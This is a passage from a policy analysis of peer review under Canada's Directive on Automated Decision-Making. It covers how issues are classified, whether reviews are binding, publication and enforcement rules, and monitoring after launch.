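The model version is easy to overlook, but if a reviewer examined version 1 and the department now runs version 3, the published findings may no longer apply.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's template, the department writes the background section. The reviewer numbers the recommendations, keeps the wording neutral and supports it with examples or evidence. The conclusion should give the reviewer's opinion on whether the plans for reducing and monitoring risks are robust enough. Neither the template nor the guide calls for a recommendation on whether to launch the system.

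### Major and minor issues

The guide defines a major issue as a significant concern about the project's validity or quality, which often requires substantial changes before launch. The template's examples are flaws in the system's design, in its data or in the interpretation of results, and any evidence of bias or inaccuracy. A minor issue does not undermine the system's overall quality. It might be a small factual error, an ambiguous sentence, or a suggestion to use different metrics or run more tests.

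These examples could favour a department that avoids looking for problems. Suppose one team finds that its tool's error rate is three times as high for people who need an interpreter as for everyone else. The reviewer reports this evidence of bias as a major issue. A second team never measures the rate, and its reviewer suggests an extra test, which fits the guide's examples of minor issues, although the second tool may be just as biased. The guide's definition is broad enough that a careful reviewer can treat the missing test as a major issue.

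### One report or two

The guide calls for a single report at levels 2 and 3. If several reviewers take part, the department should assign one to combine their work. At level 4, the guide calls for at least two independent reports. The 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires two experts at level 4 but refers only to "the complete review", so the guide seems to have added the second report.

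Separate reports show where reviewers disagree. In a combined report, a statistician and a privacy lawyer who disagree about how serious a problem is have to settle on one label, and the guide does not provide for a dissent.

However, two reports give a department a second opinion only if both cover the whole system. If it hires one technical expert and one ethics expert, and each stays within their own field, neither checks the other's work.

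### Whether an adverse review can stop a launch

The project lead drafts a response to the report, setting out corrective actions and commitments and giving reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the program considers the report and response before launch. The department then publishes the report in English and French on the Open Government Portal before the system goes into production.

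Under the 2023 text of the directive, peer review is advisory, so a department can launch a system despite an adverse review. It meets the requirement by consulting qualified experts and publishing the outcome, whatever they conclude. Suppose a reviewer reports a major issue in a benefits tool and recommends retraining the model. The department could reply that officers will catch the errors. It could then publish the report on Monday and launch on Tuesday, leaving the public a day to react, and still satisfy the peer review clause. The clause sets no minimum interval between publication and launch and does not require the department to fix anything first.

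The 2023 text requires the deputy head to approve a launch at level 3 and the Treasury Board to approve one at level 4. Under the guide, the report goes only to the Assistant Deputy Minister, so those with the formal power to refuse a launch may not receive it unless they ask. The 2023 text requires no approval at level 2, but the proposed approval at that level would come from the Assistant Deputy Minister, who would already have the report.

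A reviewer can also delay a launch indirectly. The guide tells reviewers to pause when the AIA needs correcting, and the department cannot publish a review that isn't finished. But the department could end the agreement and find another reviewer, and the guide does not require it to disclose that an earlier reviewer left.

There are good reasons not to give reviewers a veto. A reviewer spends only a few weeks or months with a system, may misunderstand it, and does not answer to the public for delays in paying benefits. A veto would also give departments a stronger reason to pick lenient reviewers. A middle course would be to require the Assistant Deputy Minister to publish reasons for launching a system with a major issue unresolved. The guide comes close, but only encourages departments to publish their responses.

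### How publication became mandatory

For the directive's first four years, a department could keep a completed peer review private. In the third review of the directive, Bitar and colleagues called this "a missed opportunity for the government". They also found it unclear when departments should conduct reviews. They recommended that a plain language summary be mandatory and that departments complete reviews before deployment. In the autumn of 2022, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* proposed publishing reviews either in full or in summary.

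The Treasury Board adopted both the duty to publish and the deadline. The amendments took effect on 25 April 2023, and the Government of Canada announced these transition dates:

- Systems developed or procured from 25 April 2023 had until 25 October 2023 to comply.
- Existing systems had until 25 April 2024.

If a system was already in use and affecting clients, its department could no longer publish a review before production. The department presumably had to publish one by the April 2024 deadline.

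### The full review or a summary

The guide is stricter than the 2023 directive about what departments publish.

| | Directive (2023) | Guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document | Full review or plain language summary | Full report, with a summary only where security, intellectual property or privacy limits disclosure |
| Justification for a summary | Not required | Required to be clear |
| Location | Any Government of Canada website | Open Government Portal |
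| Department's response | Not mentioned | Publication encouraged |

The 2025 amendment appears to have kept the choice between a full review and a summary, since the updated guide still describes the requirement that way. A department that chose a summary for convenience would therefore go against the guide but probably not the directive.

Even under the guide, departments could often cite intellectual property to publish a summary instead of the full review, since any department that buys its software can point to the supplier's rights. The guide does not name anyone to judge whether this justification is good enough. It also does not mention the better option of removing the protected passages and publishing the rest.

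The department writes the summary "in consultation with the reviewer", but the reviewer has no right to approve it. If a report described a 14% error rate for people who need an interpreter, and the summary mentioned only "opportunities to improve performance for some groups", the reviewer could object. But the guide also requires reviewers to keep the process confidential, so they may not be free to publish a correction.

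The wording of the requirement may also have become looser. The 2023 text calls for a summary "of the findings", but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's November 2024 draft removes those three words. Read literally, the draft would let a department describe the review without disclosing what the reviewer found. However, the guide refers to a summary of the final report, which suggests that the findings should still be included, and the Secretariat may only have been shortening the sentence.

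At levels 3 and 4, the 2023 text also requires the department to publish plain language documentation as part of its notice to clients, including the "results of any reviews or audits". These should include the findings of a peer review. The November 2024 draft would move this duty into the published explanation of how a system works and extend it to every level.

### What is public so far

It is unclear how many departments have published a peer review. One page of listings on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows five departmental AIAs:

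| System | Department | AIA released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ArriveCAN proof of vaccination recognition | Public Health Agency of Canada | 27 October 2021 |
| Mental Health Benefit | Veterans Affairs Canada | 9 December 2022 |
| Tools for privately sponsored refugee applications | Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada | 16 December 2022 |
| Support for disability benefit decisions | Veterans Affairs Canada | 8 January 2024 |
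| Remote Reporting, which has facial recognition among its keywords | Canada Border Services Agency | 13 November 2024 |

The page includes no peer reviews. It also omits impact levels, so readers can't tell from the listings which of the five systems needed a review. A web search for published reviews also found none. This is weak evidence about what departments have done, because nobody has searched the whole portal for this purpose and the 2023 directive allows publication on any federal website, including a program page that few people would find.

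At least one system at the immigration department, IRCC, needed a review. The department's assessment (IRCC, 2023) gave it 52 points and placed it at level 2. The results repeat the peer review requirement from Appendix C but don't show whether the department met it. The University of Ottawa's account of Bronson and Millar's workshops mentions an earlier review, so one certainly began, but there was no duty to publish the result at that time.

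There seems to be no public count of completed peer reviews. The closest figure is an old count of AIAs by Bitar and colleagues, who found five on the portal by the time of the third review. They suggested that the pandemic, the directive's limited application to older systems and a lack of awareness might explain the low number.

An outsider might struggle to confirm that a published review came out on time. The report should give the date of the review, and a portal record gives a release date, but the guide does not call for the system's launch date. A public table listing each system's impact level, review and launch date would solve this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* lists something similar, a public register of automated decision systems, among participants' requests for future reviews. They also asked for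 stronger oversight and a study of whether the existing requirements work.

### Enforcement

The Secretariat addressed part of this in 2024. Its fourth review had a stated goal of increasing and verifying compliance, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's slides proposed three measures:

- The Assistant Deputy Minister would approve the summary of fairness and compliance that the department sends to the Secretariat before production.
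- The Secretariat would publish a yearly summary of departments' reporting on the portal.
- Canada's Chief Information Officer would monitor how departments apply the directive and recommend improvements.

The first measure probably took effect, but it is not clear whether the other two did.

The compliance summary could give an adverse review more weight. An Assistant Deputy Minister who has read about a serious bias problem would have to approve a statement that the system is fair, and the Secretariat could compare that statement with the published report. But the summary is still the department's own account, and the draft does not require the Secretariat to check or approve it before launch. The proposed monitoring power extends only to recommendations.

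The 2024 draft also removes the directive's section on consequences. The Secretariat's reason was that the section duplicated the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy that the directive supports.

Mabkhout argues in *Directive*, a French-language legal article, that government directives help guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding, and examines this directive as an example. If that is right, an applicant probably could not get a court to overturn a refusal merely because the department had skipped the peer review. The applicant might still use the missing review as evidence that the process was unfair, especially if the system made an error that a reviewer would probably have caught.

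### After launch

Peer review must take place before a system goes into production, and the guide does not provide for further outside review at fixed intervals. The directive instead makes departments responsible for monitoring their own systems. A department sees complaints and appeals every day and can act on them faster than a visiting expert. However, a team that has defended its system against a reviewer's criticism may be slow to recognize the same problem in its monitoring data.

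Some critics want stricter safeguards. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the civil society group AIGS Canada, calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With a safety case, the department would have to justify the launch, whereas under the current peer review a reviewer lists problems and the department may proceed anyway. AIGS Canada compares the safeguards it wants to those in nuclear power and aviation. Such safeguards would be excessive for a level 2 tool that sorts applications, but they are easier to defend at level 4, where the directive describes the expected effects as irreversible.

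The Secretariat's 2024 proposals go partway towards continuous monitoring. Departments would record client complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system, and use these records to correct problems. For example, if officers reversed 30% of a tool's recommendations for one group and 5% for everyone else, the department would have clear grounds to investigate. The proposals do not give outsiders regular access to these records.

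A major change to a system is another opportunity for outside review. In its scope guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat calls for a new AIA when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, changes the group of clients it affects or uses it for another service. The new AIA shows "whether new requirements are necessary". If the system remains at level 2, the department could argue that the original review is still sufficient, even though the reviewer never examined the modified system.

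Smaller changes are harder to catch. Routine maintenance, security patches and retraining that does not significantly affect how the model works do not make a system new. A department that retrains its model every three months will do so 12 times in three years. Each change may be minor, but together they could lead the model to treat some applicants quite differently from the version the reviewer saw. A sensible rule would have departments compare the current model with the last reviewed version instead of with the previous update.

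A scheduled AIA update can also raise a system from level 1 to level 2 while it is in use. The department would then need a peer review, which under the 2023 text it should have published before the system went into production. Neither that text nor the guide specifies whether the system must stop until the review is complete.
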